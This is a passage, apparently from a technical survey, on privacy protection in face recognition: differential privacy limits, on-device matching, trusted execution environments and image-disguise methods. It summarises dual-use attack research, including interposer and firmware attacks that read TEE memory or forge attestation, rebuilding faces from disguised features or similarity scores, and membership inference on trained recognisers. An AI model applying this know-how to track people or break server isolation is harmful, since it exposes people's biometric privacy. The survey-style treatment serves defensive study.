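| ScoreShield | 100 | One stored embedding | 100 |

### Why hiding the face defeats recognition

Better engineering can't remove this conflict. Suppose Anna's phone adds local noise to her selfie with a guarantee for the whole picture. Let *S* be all the noisy pictures that the bank would accept as Anna. The inequality then says that

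$$\text{share of true pairs accepted} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false accept rate}$$

NIST limits false accepts to one in 10,000. At that rate, a system with epsilon 1 can accept Anna at most 0.03% of the time, and one with epsilon 8 at most 30%. Accepting 95% of true pairs, as NIST recommends, requires an epsilon of at least ln(9,500), or about 9.2. These limits apply to every recogniser, however well trained.

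At epsilon 9.2, the guarantee would allow someone who first thought two people equally likely to have sent a picture to become 99.99% sure which of them did. A provider that can recognise Anna for the bank can also use the noisy pictures to track her. Noise might still hide things that recognition doesn't need, such as the room behind her, but cropping does that without reducing accuracy.

Noise is better suited to preventing recognisers from matching shared pictures of people. *DP-Image* (2021) adds Laplace noise to the numbers a generator uses to produce a face. ArcFace and Microsoft's face recognition service still matched most of the altered faces to the originals at a noise scale of 0.2, but failed to match most of them at a scale of 1.

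### Sending the same face again

If Anna sends her measurement of 0.8 with fresh noise at every login, the provider can average the values it receives. After 64 logins at epsilon 1, the average is as accurate as a single login at epsilon 8.

Adding the budgets gives a total of 64 for those logins, which allows for the worst case. Tighter accounting methods give smaller totals when there are many releases, but the total still grows with every release. Taking a new selfie each time doesn't avoid this, since every selfie shows the same face.

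PEEP adds fresh noise to each picture, which Chamikara and colleagues consider a protection against linking two pictures of the same person. However, the provider stores the pictures under names to train its network, so it already knows which ones to average to reduce the noise. Reusing the same noisy numbers would make averaging useless, but then the phone would be sending stored data, like a password, instead of checking a new face.

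Razeghi and Rahimi's privacy guarantee covers only one release of scores, and they say that repeated queries need further accounting. A dishonest client can rebuild a face from tens of thousands of scores, so the provider would have to divide the privacy budget among all those queries or stop answering.

### Whose photographs trained the model

A trained recogniser can reveal whose photographs its developer used, even if the developer never leaks a picture. Membership inference, which tests whether someone's photographs were used to train a model, might help people like those suing Meta, but it could also reveal that someone is in a sensitive collection.

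Training pulls each person's embeddings together, so pictures of people in the training set may form tighter clusters than pictures of other people. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, tested this on 180 recognisers trained on parts of WebFace4M, a collection of about four million pictures of 206,000 people. They varied the network, the loss, the length of training and the number of people in the training data. They measured the clusters in four ways, including the average similarity between a person's pictures.

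The table shows how often a randomly chosen member of the training set looked more like a member than a randomly chosen outsider did. Random guessing would give 50%. The ranges cover nine combinations of network and loss, each trained for 40 passes through the training data.

| People in the training set | Best single measure | All four combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99–100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 98–99% | 99–100% |
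| 50,000 | 79–86% | 85–92% |
| 100,000 | 64–73% | 68–80% |

The attack was nearly perfect against small training sets but much weaker against large ones. Longer training made it stronger, while the choice of network or loss made little difference. An 80% result would be weak evidence in court about any one person. The members' test pictures came from the training collection, so someone testing with other pictures of themselves might get a weaker signal.

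Öztürk and Marcel took the outsiders from WebFace4M too. When they used other collections, differences in pose and image quality sometimes made the attack look far more successful. Pictures of a person from the front and the side form a looser cluster, which can lead the test to wrongly classify that person as absent from the training set.

These tests check whether the developer used any pictures of a person. *Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that checks whether the developer used a particular photograph. The attack needs access to the network's internal values. Many networks store running averages of these values from training, and the attack measures how close a photograph's values come to those averages.

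### Training with noisy gradients

Differential privacy can limit membership inference. If the guarantee covers all of a person's pictures and epsilon is 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can find at most about 2.7% of members.

The usual method is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. At each step, the software takes a batch of photographs and computes the gradient for each one separately. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit *C*, so that no photograph has too much influence. It then adds the gradients together, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to *C*, and updates the network. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) gives a rough formula for the resulting budget:

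$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{B\sqrt{T}}{\sigma N}$$

Here *B* is the number of examples in a batch, *T* the number of steps, σ the amount of noise relative to *C*, and *N* the number of examples in the dataset. In this central form, the developer still sees every photograph. In federated rounds, phones can similarly clip their updates and add noise to them.

The noise does the most damage when each person has few photographs. Suppose a developer trains on a million photographs in batches of 1,000, makes 20 passes and sets σ to 1. That takes 20,000 steps, and the formula gives an epsilon of about 0.14 per photograph. Every step adds noise to all 512 numbers in Anna's vector, whether or not she is in the batch. By the end, the noise added to her vector has a typical length of √(20,000 × 512) × *C*, or about 3,200*C*, before scaling by the learning rate. If she has 100 photographs, they can contribute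 at most 2,000*C*, while ten can contribute at most 200*C*, about a sixteenth of the length of the noise.

More photographs help the network learn Anna's face but weaken her protection. The epsilon of 0.14 covers one photograph. To cover all of a person's photographs, it rises to about 1.4 for someone with ten and about 14 for someone with 100. To protect people equally, the developer can combine each person's photographs in a batch into one gradient and limit its length to *C*. Anna then has no more influence than anyone else, but the network learns less from her extra photographs.

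Öztürk and Marcel left testing DP-SGD on face recognisers to future work. Of the training choices they tested, only training on more people substantially reduced the membership signal, and that requires collecting more faces.

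## Running recognition on the user's device or in isolated hardware

Adding noise to Anna's picture hides her face only to the extent that it stops the bank from recognising her. Recognition can use her exact picture if it runs where the provider can't see the data, most simply on her own phone. If it must run on a server, a trusted execution environment (TEE) can isolate it from the server's owner, though researchers have broken that isolation several times since 2025.

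### How Face ID works

Face ID, which unlocks Apple's phones, runs in the Secure Enclave, a processor separate from the one that runs apps. Apple describes the process roughly as follows:

1. When Anna enrols, the camera sends images of her face to the Secure Enclave over a protected connection.
2. The Secure Enclave converts the images into templates, encrypts them and stores them.
3. Each time she unlocks the phone, the camera sends a new image and the Secure Enclave compares it with the templates.
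4. The rest of the phone learns only whether the face matched.

Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017) says that the phone discards each image after converting it into a template. The phone keeps the templates from enrolment and sometimes adds one from a later unlock to improve matching. Apple doesn't receive any of this data, and the phone leaves it out of backups. A second neural network checks for photographs and masks used to fool the system.

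Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone at one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *2019 security guide reviews Apple biometrics and encryption technology upgrades*. That is a hundredth of NIST's limit, although the chance is higher for twins and siblings.

With on-device matching, there is no central database to steal, so a thief has to break into phones one at a time. But developing the matching system still requires training images. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, Apple developed its matching networks using more than a billion images, including infrared and depth images from studies whose participants had consented.

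### What a website receives from a passkey

Anna can also use Face ID to log in to her bank without sending the bank any face data. A passkey replaces her password with two linked numbers, a private key that the bank never receives and a public key that it stores. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, explains in *How FIDO Works* that the device creates a new pair for each account. At login, the bank sends a random number called a challenge. Anna's face unlocks the private key, the phone signs the challenge with it, and the bank checks the signature with the public key.

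RSA, an older signature method, shows the principle with small numbers. Suppose Anna's private key is 7, her public key is 3, and both sides divide by 33 and keep the remainder. The bank sends the challenge 4. The phone replies with

$$4^7 \bmod 33 = 16$$

and the bank checks that

$$16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$$

Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but real keys are far too large for that. Most passkeys also use elliptic curves instead of RSA. The bank sends a new challenge each time, so an eavesdropper can't log in by reusing an old signature. Someone who steals the bank's database gets public keys, which contain nothing about anyone's face and can't be used to log in.

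A valid signature doesn't prove that the phone recognised Anna's face, because a PIN can also unlock a passkey. Apple lets apps refuse the passcode as a fallback, but someone who knows Anna's passcode may be able to enrol a second face on her phone.

### What a phone cannot do alone

A match on a phone shows that the person holding it enrolled their face on it, but not who they are. When Anna opens an account, the bank wants to compare her face with her passport photo. Her phone could do this, but a fraudster could modify the app on their own phone to report a match every time. The bank can't use the Secure Enclave to prove that the comparison was genuine, because apps can keep keys there but can't run their own recogniser in it. The bank therefore asks for the pictures and compares them on a server.

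Security hardware is also easier to attack when the attacker owns the device. Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, accepts a PIN in place of a face. Restoring an older copy of a computer's security data could erase the record of failed guesses, so some computers use special counters to prevent this. *Hello Again* (2026) describes a custom circuit board that attacks this protection to guess PINs by brute force.

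Losing the phone causes another problem, because backups leave out Face ID data. A new phone has no record of Anna's face and will enrol whoever sets it up. She may be able to restore her passkeys from a cloud account, but she first has to prove that the account is hers. If the bank asks for a selfie and a passport to restore her access, an image of her face still ends up on a server.

On-device matching also works poorly for galleries. A phone could store a large gallery, but if a casino copied its list of known cheats to every guard's phone, one compromised phone would expose the whole list. A shared camera at an office door that stores every employee's template has the same problem. Employees could instead carry their own templates on a card or phone and present them at the door. The door would then need no gallery, but its camera would still capture their faces.

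### Trusted execution environments, step by step

A TEE is meant to give a server something like the Secure Enclave. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the processor blocks other software from the protected memory, and that many designs also encrypt it. Current versions, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Even the hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines, should not be able to read its memory.

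Suppose a verification company runs its recogniser this way on a rented server. Anna's selfie would go through these steps:

1. The server starts the virtual machine, and the processor encrypts its memory with a key that the server's administrators don't have.
2. The processor or its security firmware computes a hash of the software as it loads. This hash is called the measurement, and changing a single line of the recogniser would change it.
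3. Anna's app sends a random number and asks for an attestation report. The virtual machine creates a key pair for the connection, and the hardware signs a report that covers the measurement, the public key and the random number.
4. The app checks the report. If it is valid, the app encrypts the selfie so that only this virtual machine can read it.
5. The bank's key server makes the same check, then releases the key that decrypts Anna's stored template.
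6. The recogniser decrypts the selfie and the template in protected memory, compares them, returns yes or no, and deletes both.

In symbols, the report is

$$\text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(H(\text{software}),\; H(\text{public key}),\; \text{random number}\big)$$

where *H* is a hash function. The app confirms that the chip's maker has certified the signing key, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurement belongs to a version of the software it trusts. Real reports also identify the firmware version, so the app can refuse a server with known flaws.

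Step 5 avoids the weakness of ordinary encryption because the bank releases the key only to a particular program, not to the server's administrators.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is trustworthy. A recogniser that saves a copy of every selfie to an ordinary disk would still produce a valid report. Anna's protection, including the deletion in step 6, therefore depends on somebody thoroughly inspecting the source code, compiling it independently and confirming that it produces the same measurement as the one in the report.

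### Speed on graphics processors

Large recognition services often use graphics processors, which need protection too. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the TEE to the graphics processor and encrypts the data travelling to and from it. Researchers have measured the resulting slowdown mainly on language models.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that protection reduced the output of a well-configured B200 processor by about 1–3%, but that standard software settings could raise the loss to 30–40%. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports that two models produced 17.7% and 21.1% more text without protection. The gap was 45–70% in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025),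 where the server kept loading different models and had to encrypt each one before sending it to the processor. A face recogniser can stay loaded, so it should avoid most of that overhead.

Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest how much protection would slow a face recogniser. Encrypting an uncompressed face crop of about 38 kilobytes for transfer takes only a few microseconds. Protection also adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction sent to the graphics processor, and these delays accumulate because a network consists of many operations. In a test with about 181 operations per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the server sent the operations one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them as a single recorded sequence. A recogniser performs the same operations for every face, so the second approach should suit it.

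Face ID shows that isolated hardware can run face recognition for millions of people, but each phone recognises only its owner. Published ideas for servers are more tentative. *It Takes Two to #MeToo* (2018) suggests a biometric database in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that accepts new records but reveals only whether a fingerprint matches one of them. *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition* (2026) lists TEEs as a way to compare unencrypted iris templates. Either design could work for faces, since the TEE would run an ordinary recogniser with no loss of accuracy.

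### Attacks on the hardware

Early TEEs on personal computers protected up to 512 megabytes of memory. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the makers dropped some of the earlier safeguards so that TEEs on servers could protect up to a terabyte. This left two weaknesses that an attacker can exploit by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot.

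The first weakness is that the same data stored at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Suppose a memory location holds either "yes" or "no", and the attacker sees the encrypted values K7, P2 and K7 in turn. The first and third answers must be the same and the second must be different, so an attacker who learns one of them knows all three. Chuang and colleagues used this kind of leak to extract the keys that certify Intel attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can make an ordinary server pass for a protected one, and Anna's app would send it her selfie.

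The second weakness is that the processor can't check whether encrypted data is current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that stops some writes from reaching memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. On Intel TDX, the researchers used it to read data from a protected virtual machine and to give a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one.

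Other attacks need no interposer. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two that researchers disclosed in November 2026. Mior interferes with how an AMD server sets up memory protection at startup, and it worked in all 1,000 attempts. Skyfall reads data left in the processor's cache. The researchers used it to recover a disk encryption key from a test machine they had modified to pause at the right moment. On a face recognition server, such a key might unlock every stored template.

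| Attack | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | A $50 interposer on a server with older DDR4 memory | Extracted secrets from protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | An interposer setup costing under $1,000, and control of the operating system | Extracted Intel attestation keys and secrets from AMD machines |
| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit to install a $159 interposer, and control of the server's software | Read protected memory and forged attestation on Intel TDX |
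| Skyfall (2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Recovered data from AMD machines |
| Mior (2026) | Control of the hypervisor and startup firmware, and a device such as a graphics card | Read and changed memory and forged attestation on AMD machines |

An attacker can't install an interposer over the internet. De Meulemeester and colleagues say possible attackers include data centre staff, people who tamper with hardware during delivery, and authorities that compel access. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop the Battering RAM attack, says it can leave no trace.

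### What the makers have done

Intel and AMD treat physical attacks differently from software attacks. In its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, Intel repeats that its products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD says the same of SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and adds that it plans no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so servers already in use will remain vulnerable.

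AMD fixed Mior and Skyfall in processor updates dated 12 August 2026, but The Hacker News reported that server makers would get the full firmware for Skyfall only in November and for Mior in December. Customers then have to wait for their server maker to release it. The firmware version in the attestation report should show which servers are still exposed, but it is unreliable if the attacker has the secret behind the report's signature. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted that secret from an older AMD server processor, EPYC Milan, using software alone.

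Even when a report is genuine, an attacker can let Anna's app check a real protected server and then divert her connection to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes tests of seven ways to tie a report to a connection, none of which prevented this attack. The flaw affected Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI features on WhatsApp messages in TEEs.

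One response is to check who owns the server. Attestation doesn't identify the company operating a machine, so *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a signed statement that links a particular Intel machine to a named owner. AMD has a similar scheme for registered cloud companies, and Sakurai's TEE Anchor works with several makers' processors and adds about 5 milliseconds to each check. These schemes can stop a criminal from passing off another server as one of Amazon's, but they can't prevent Amazon, or a technician in its data centre, from attacking a server that Amazon owns.

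### Whom Anna still has to trust

With on-device matching, Anna has to trust the maker of her phone, which designs the hardware and controls its updates. With a TEE, she also depends on several companies she may never have heard of.

How well a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects faces depends most on who physically controls the server. If the verification company owns its servers, the TEE offers little protection against it, because the company can open the machines and control all the software around the TEE. If the company rents from a cloud host, the company's staff can't reach the memory modules, so a physical attack requires someone at the host to take part or let an attacker in. A TEE is therefore most useful when different companies run the recogniser and own the hardware, and they are unlikely to collude. Methods that compute on encrypted or secret-shared data don't rely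 on the hardware, but need far more computation.

Anna must also trust the processor's maker to protect its signing keys and fix flaws, and trust that the people who inspected the recogniser's code did so properly. She can't check an attestation report herself, so she relies on the bank's app to reject a bad one, and the bank can change the app with any update.

Isolation also doesn't protect information that the recogniser is designed to reveal. If it returns exact similarity scores, a dishonest client with enough queries can rebuild Anna's face from them. A stalker could also identify her by uploading her photograph, unless the approved software in the TEE limited who could search and how often.

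## Disguising the image before upload

Anna could have her phone disguise the picture before sending it, instead of relying on isolated hardware in a data centre. Disguising it takes little extra computing, and researchers have proposed many methods since 2022.

Most of these methods rely on a difference between people and neural networks. Someone who squints at a portrait can't see the eyelashes or skin texture but still recognises the person from the broad patches of light and dark. A network can learn to tell people apart using much of the detail that squinting removes. According to *FaceLinkGen* (2026), the field's main assumption is that machines recognise faces from fine, high-frequency detail, while people mostly see coarse, low-frequency content.

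### From pixels to frequency channels

To separate coarse content from fine, most of these methods use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG also uses to compress photographs. The software divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to a fine checkerboard. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the brightness of a pixel on a scale from −128 to 127. The weight of the pattern with *u* half-waves across and *v* half-waves down is

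$$F(u,v) = \frac{c_u c_v}{4} \sum_{x=0}^{7} \sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y) \cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16} \cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

where *c*₀ is 1/√2 and every other *c* is 1.

Suppose the left half of a block has brightness 50 and the right half 30. The flat pattern's weight, called the DC component, is 320, eight times the average brightness. The patterns with 1, 3, 5 and 7 half-waves across get weights of 72, −25, 17 and −14, and the other 59 weights are zero. If the software deletes the DC component and reverses the transform, the left half becomes 10 and the right half −10, so the average brightness is lost but the edge remains.

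The software then collects each pattern's weights from all the blocks into a frequency channel, which is itself a small picture of the face. A colour photograph has three components (brightness and two measures of colour), so it produces 3 × 64 = 192 channels. *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition with Learnable Privacy Budgets in Frequency Domain* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the DC channels hold 91.6% of the energy, a measure of signal strength, but that deleting them only reduced a recogniser's accuracy on LFW from 99.68% to 99.48%.

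A face crop of 112 by 112 pixels contains only 14 by 14 blocks, so each channel would be tiny. The frequency methods usually enlarge the crop eightfold in each direction first, so that each original pixel fills a block. Enlarging adds no information, so the 64 weights in a block depend only on that pixel and its immediate neighbours. The DC channel is then almost a copy of the picture, and the other channels record how each pixel differs from those around it. Anyone who receives enough of these differences without noise can, in principle, add them up across the picture and recover everything except its overall brightness and tint. Deleting the DC channel therefore hides the face much better from people than from computers.

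### Ji and colleagues: noise where it does least harm

In Ji and colleagues' method, the phone deletes the three DC channels and adds Laplace noise to the other 189. Each number in those channels has its own noise budget. The total is fixed, but training moves more of it, and so less noise, to the numbers that help most in telling people apart:

$$\text{noise scale}_i = \frac{\max_i - \min_i}{\varepsilon_i}, \qquad \sum_i \varepsilon_i = \varepsilon$$

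Here max and min are the largest and smallest values that position *i* took in two large photo collections. The phone sends the 189 noisy channels. The provider's recogniser is an ordinary network that accepts 189 channels instead of three, and it trains on channels with the same kind of noise.

With an average budget of 0.5 per number, the recogniser scored 99.48% on LFW, compared with 99.60% for an ordinary one trained on the same photographs. Adding noise to the pixels instead, with the same average budget, reduced accuracy to 84.78%. But the budgets add up to about 1.2 million for the whole picture, so the formal privacy guarantee is almost meaningless, and any real protection has to come from the difficulty of removing the noise.

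Ji and colleagues tried to undo the disguise in two ways. They reversed the transform and cleaned up the result with standard noise-reduction software, but saw no recognisable face, even after restoring the correct DC channels. They also trained a U-Net, a network that converts one picture into another, to turn disguised images back into photographs, but it produced only blurred faces.

Mi, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Trainable Feature Subtraction* that this second attack may have failed because the training steps and batches were too large for the U-Net to learn properly. Using smaller steps and batches and 1.3 million training pictures, they partly recovered the faces.

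### DuetFace: splitting the channels between phone and server

In *DuetFace* (Mi, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the phone keeps the ten strongest channels of each colour component and sends the server the other 54 from each, 162 in all, without adding noise. The provider trains a large network for the server and a small one for the phone, both on ordinary photographs.

The server's network did well by itself on LFW, but it had trouble with turned heads. On CFP-FP, which compares frontal pictures with profiles, it scored 95.86%, against 98.30% for an unprotected recogniser. Without the coarse channels, it focused on the wrong parts of the picture. The phone therefore runs its small network on the channels it kept and sends the server four masks, grids of numbers that mark where the important features are. At each of four stages, the server uses a mask *R* to strengthen the matching parts of its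 own data *F*:

$$F' = w\,(F \odot R) + F$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying position by position, and training sets the weight *w*. With the masks, accuracy on CFP-FP rose to 97.79%. Total processing time for 64 faces rose from 0.85 to 2.2 seconds. Mi and colleagues also propose leaving the enlargement to the server, which would cut the upload to about the size of an ordinary face crop.

They trained U-Nets to rebuild the photographs, then tested the results with ArcFace. It compared pairs of faces with 52% accuracy when the attack used the channels and 57% when it used the masks, not much better than guessing. A year later, many of the same researchers contradicted this result. In *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Random Frequency Components* (Mi, Huang and colleagues, 2023), they rebuilt faces from DuetFace's channels well enough for a recogniser to score 96.52%. The original attack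 had been trained on at most 100,000 pictures.

### PartialFace: nine random channels

The 2023 paper also introduced PartialFace, which sends much less data. The phone deletes the ten strongest of the 64 channels in each colour component and divides the other 54 into six groups of nine. For each upload, it randomly chooses one group and one of six orders, and sends only that group's channels in that order.

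Always sending the same group would reduce accuracy. In a test with a smaller network, an unprotected recogniser found 90.35% of true pairs on IJB-C, while recognisers that each used one fixed group averaged 80.73%. Each fixed-group recogniser concentrated on a few areas, such as the forehead or cheeks. PartialFace trains one network on all the groups, using 18 randomly disguised versions of every photograph. It found 88.48% of true pairs. The network doesn't need the phone's choice of group or order as an input.

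Mi and colleagues attacked PartialFace and earlier methods with U-Nets, then measured how well a recogniser could use the rebuilt faces:

| Method | Recogniser's accuracy on rebuilt faces |
|---|---|
| DuetFace | 96.52% |
| Ji and colleagues | 79.60% |
| PartialFace | 65.35% |

PartialFace did best, but 65% is still well above guessing. The random choice adds little security by itself, because there are only 36 combinations and the provider gives the full list to every phone. The researchers trained a separate attack for each combination and report that even the attack trained for the right combination produced a blurred face.

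Each of these attacks used a single upload. If Anna logs in repeatedly, the provider will have received all six groups after about 15 logins on average, although from different selfies.

### MinusFace: recognising people from the leftovers

JPEG compression discards details that people hardly notice. The difference between the original photograph and the compressed version looks almost empty but still contains traces of the face. MinusFace, the method in the 2024 paper, trains a network to copy a face and keeps only the difference between the original and the copy.

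If the software subtracted one picture from the other directly, a perfect copy would leave nothing to recognise. It therefore works on the 192 frequency channels, where many different sets of numbers convert to the same picture. Let *x* be the channels of the original, *g*(*x*) the channels of the copy, and *r* = *x* − *g*(*x*) the difference, or residue. Training minimises

$$5\,\|d(r)\|_1 + L_{\text{ArcFace}}(r)$$

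where *d* converts channels back into pixels. The first term makes the residue look blank as a picture, and the second makes it useful for recognising people.

The phone then shuffles the residue's channels at random and converts them into a picture. Suppose each pixel is computed from three channels as *a* + 2*b* − *c*. Two pixels with residues (1, 1, 3) and (5, −1, 3) both come out as 0, so the picture is blank. Reversing the order of the channels gives (3, 1, 1) and (3, −1, 5), and the pixels become 4 and −4, which makes the difference between them visible. Mi and colleagues report that in real pictures, faint facial outlines survive the shuffle while the texture turns into meaningless patches of colour.

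The phone sends one picture of the usual size, which took 69 milliseconds to produce on a laptop. The provider trains a new recogniser on three randomly shuffled copies of every photograph.

The U-Net attack that partly recovered faces from earlier methods produced only a heavy blur from MinusFace. An attack trained on one channel order also failed on the others, and the number of possible orders has 357 digits. The protection is weaker than this number implies, because the recogniser can handle any order without knowing it, and an attacker's network might learn to do the same. Mi and colleagues judged the rebuilt faces by their visual resemblance to the originals, which doesn't show whether a recogniser could still identify them.

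### AdvFace: altering what the server stores

AdvFace, the method of Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-preserving Adversarial Facial Features*, protects Anna from a database thief but not from the provider. Her phone runs the first three layers of a recogniser and sends the resulting features, which are easy to turn back into a picture. The server, which the method assumes is trustworthy, disguises them before storing them:

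1. It rebuilds Anna's face from the features, using its own version of the attacker's network.
2. It computes new features from the rebuilt face.
3. It changes these features in 40 small steps, each in the direction that most damages the picture the attack network would produce.
4. It stores the changed features and discards the ones from the phone.

If *S* is the attack network and *x̃* the rebuilt face, each step is

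$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_z \|S(z_t) - \tilde{x}\|_1\big)$$

Small steps are meant to keep the features useful for recognition. The existing recogniser works without retraining, but its accuracy on LFW fell from 98.13% to 96.43%. Retraining the server's part on the altered features raised accuracy to 97.78%.

On LFW, the recogniser accepted 97.40% of faces rebuilt from ordinary features but only 4.03% of those rebuilt from altered ones. On two harder collections, it accepted 17% and 18% of the faces rebuilt from altered features. However, the attacker's network had trained only on ordinary features. An attacker who knew about AdvFace could produce altered features from public photographs and train on those instead.

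### FracFace: shuffling in a repeating pattern

*FracFace* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces the 192 channels to 162 by deleting mainly low-frequency ones, then keeps 81 and rearranges them. The order comes from a fractal, a pattern that repeats at different scales. Suppose the basic pattern is 2, 3, 1 and there are nine channels in three groups. The pattern first puts the groups in the order 2, 3, 1, then reorders the channels within each group the same way, which gives 5, 6, 4, 8, 9, 7, 2, 3, 1.

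The phone sends the rearranged channels, and the provider trains its recogniser on photographs disguised in the same way. Dai and colleagues report 99.69% accuracy on LFW, compared with 99.73% without protection. They tested attacks based on a U-Net and two models that generate realistic faces. They say FracFace resists attacks 15% to 60% better than existing methods.

They also describe the rearrangement as irreversible, but reordering channels loses no information, so anyone who knows the order can reverse it. Only the deleted channels are lost, and the remaining ones may contain much of the same information.

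### DecoyFace: sending part of someone else's face

In *DecoyFace*, published in July, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) try to give attackers a clear picture of the wrong person, because attackers who get a blurred result can tell that they need a better attack.

As in AdvFace, Anna's phone runs the first part of the recogniser, which produces 64 channels of features. To find out which parts of the features reveal the face, the researchers trained a network to rebuild photographs from them and measured which changes to the features affected the photographs most. They then split the feature space into the 32 directions that matter most for rebuilding and the 32 that matter less.

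For each upload, the phone replaces Anna's data in the sensitive directions with data from another person, the decoy. It divides the remaining data into 16 groups, keeps three, and fills the other 13 from a bank of 5,000 celebrity photographs. Finally, it multiplies everything by a random power of two between 1/8 and 8. The server removes the sensitive directions, which now hold the decoy's data, then rescales the rest and passes it to a recogniser trained on data disguised in the same way.

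Ren and colleagues used a U-Net to attack DecoyFace and several earlier methods. The table shows how many of the rebuilt LFW pictures contained a detectable face, and how many of those faces a separate recogniser matched to the right person.

| Method | Contained a face | Matched the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 99.92% | 100% |
| DuetFace | 99.88% | 100% |
| AdvFace | 99.83% | 100% |
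| FracFace | 60.16% | 95.96% |
| MinusFace | 87.02% | 83.61% |
| DecoyFace | 99.88% | 2.93% |

The researchers had to recreate AdvFace and FracFace because there was no official code, and they had an interest in their own method winning. Still, a recogniser could identify most of the people in the faces rebuilt from MinusFace, which shows why blur is a poor measure of privacy. A second attack, with a more modern generator, was less successful against MinusFace, at 38%, and identified the right person in only 0.74% of DecoyFace's pictures.

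DecoyFace's protection is fragile. On CPLFW, a collection of face photos with many turned heads, the attack identified 2.63% of people when three of Anna's 16 groups were kept. Keeping four raised this to 83.48%, while accuracy hardly changed. Keeping two cut accuracy from 91.15% to 80.98%. Without the random scaling, the attack identified 72.89% of people. An attacker could probably undo the scaling, since the server itself adjusts for it.

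Ren and colleagues also attacked the data that the server recovers after removing the decoy, and identified only 0.04% of people on LFW. But the server can recognise Anna from that data, so it must still contain her identity. A curious provider could compute her embedding and rebuild her face from the embedding.

The rebuilt picture may also cast suspicion on someone else. On CPLFW, about 30% of the rebuilt faces matched the intended decoy, and most of the rest matched someone who was neither the decoy nor the person in the original photograph.

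### Accuracy and speed

The table gives accuracy on LFW and CFP-FP, and the share of true pairs found on IJB-C at a false accept rate of one in 10,000. The first six rows come from the MinusFace paper, which used the same unprotected baseline throughout. The last column shows how many numbers the phone sends, relative to an ordinary face crop.

| Method | LFW | CFP-FP | IJB-C | Upload size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
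| Unprotected ArcFace | 99.77% | 98.30% | 95.60% | 1× |
| Ji and colleagues | 99.77% | 96.97% | 94.43% | 63× |
| DuetFace | 99.82% | 97.79% | 95.30% | 54× |
| PartialFace | 99.80% | 97.63% | 94.93% | 9× |
| MinusFace | 99.78% | 96.92% | 94.70% | 1× |
| AdvFace | 98.45% | 92.21% | 74.39% | 5.3× |
| Unprotected ArcFace (FracFace's test) | 99.73% | 96.83% | 93.69% | 1× |
| FracFace | 99.69% | 96.14% | 94.09% | 27× |
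| DecoyFace | 99.77% | 95.54% | 93.35% | 5.3× |

Disguised images are appealing for their accuracy and speed. DuetFace, PartialFace, MinusFace and the method of Ji and colleagues miss at most about a quarter more true pairs on IJB-C than the unprotected recogniser. Disguising the image takes a fraction of a second, and the provider can run an ordinary network at close to its usual speed.

AdvFace does much worse on IJB-C, though this result comes from the MinusFace researchers' recreation of it. FracFace's result is also uncertain, because Ren and colleagues' recreation found only 87.34% of true pairs. They give no unprotected baseline for DecoyFace, but they used the same type of network and training photographs as the MinusFace paper. DecoyFace misses about 50% more true pairs than that paper's baseline.

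### Can recognition and appearance be separated?

All seven methods assume that the information a machine uses to recognise a face can be separated from the information a person uses to see it. The accuracy results partly support this assumption, because recognisers work well on pictures that look like noise. But the results don't rule out that a computer could turn the noise back into a face.

Even if the picture were perfectly disguised, the provider would still have the embedding that its recogniser computes from it. Mi and colleagues tried to reconstruct faces from PartialFace's embeddings, got only blurs, and argued that embeddings are too compact to reconstruct faces well. Diffusion models have since produced realistic faces from embeddings, including those computed by recognisers that receive disguised images.

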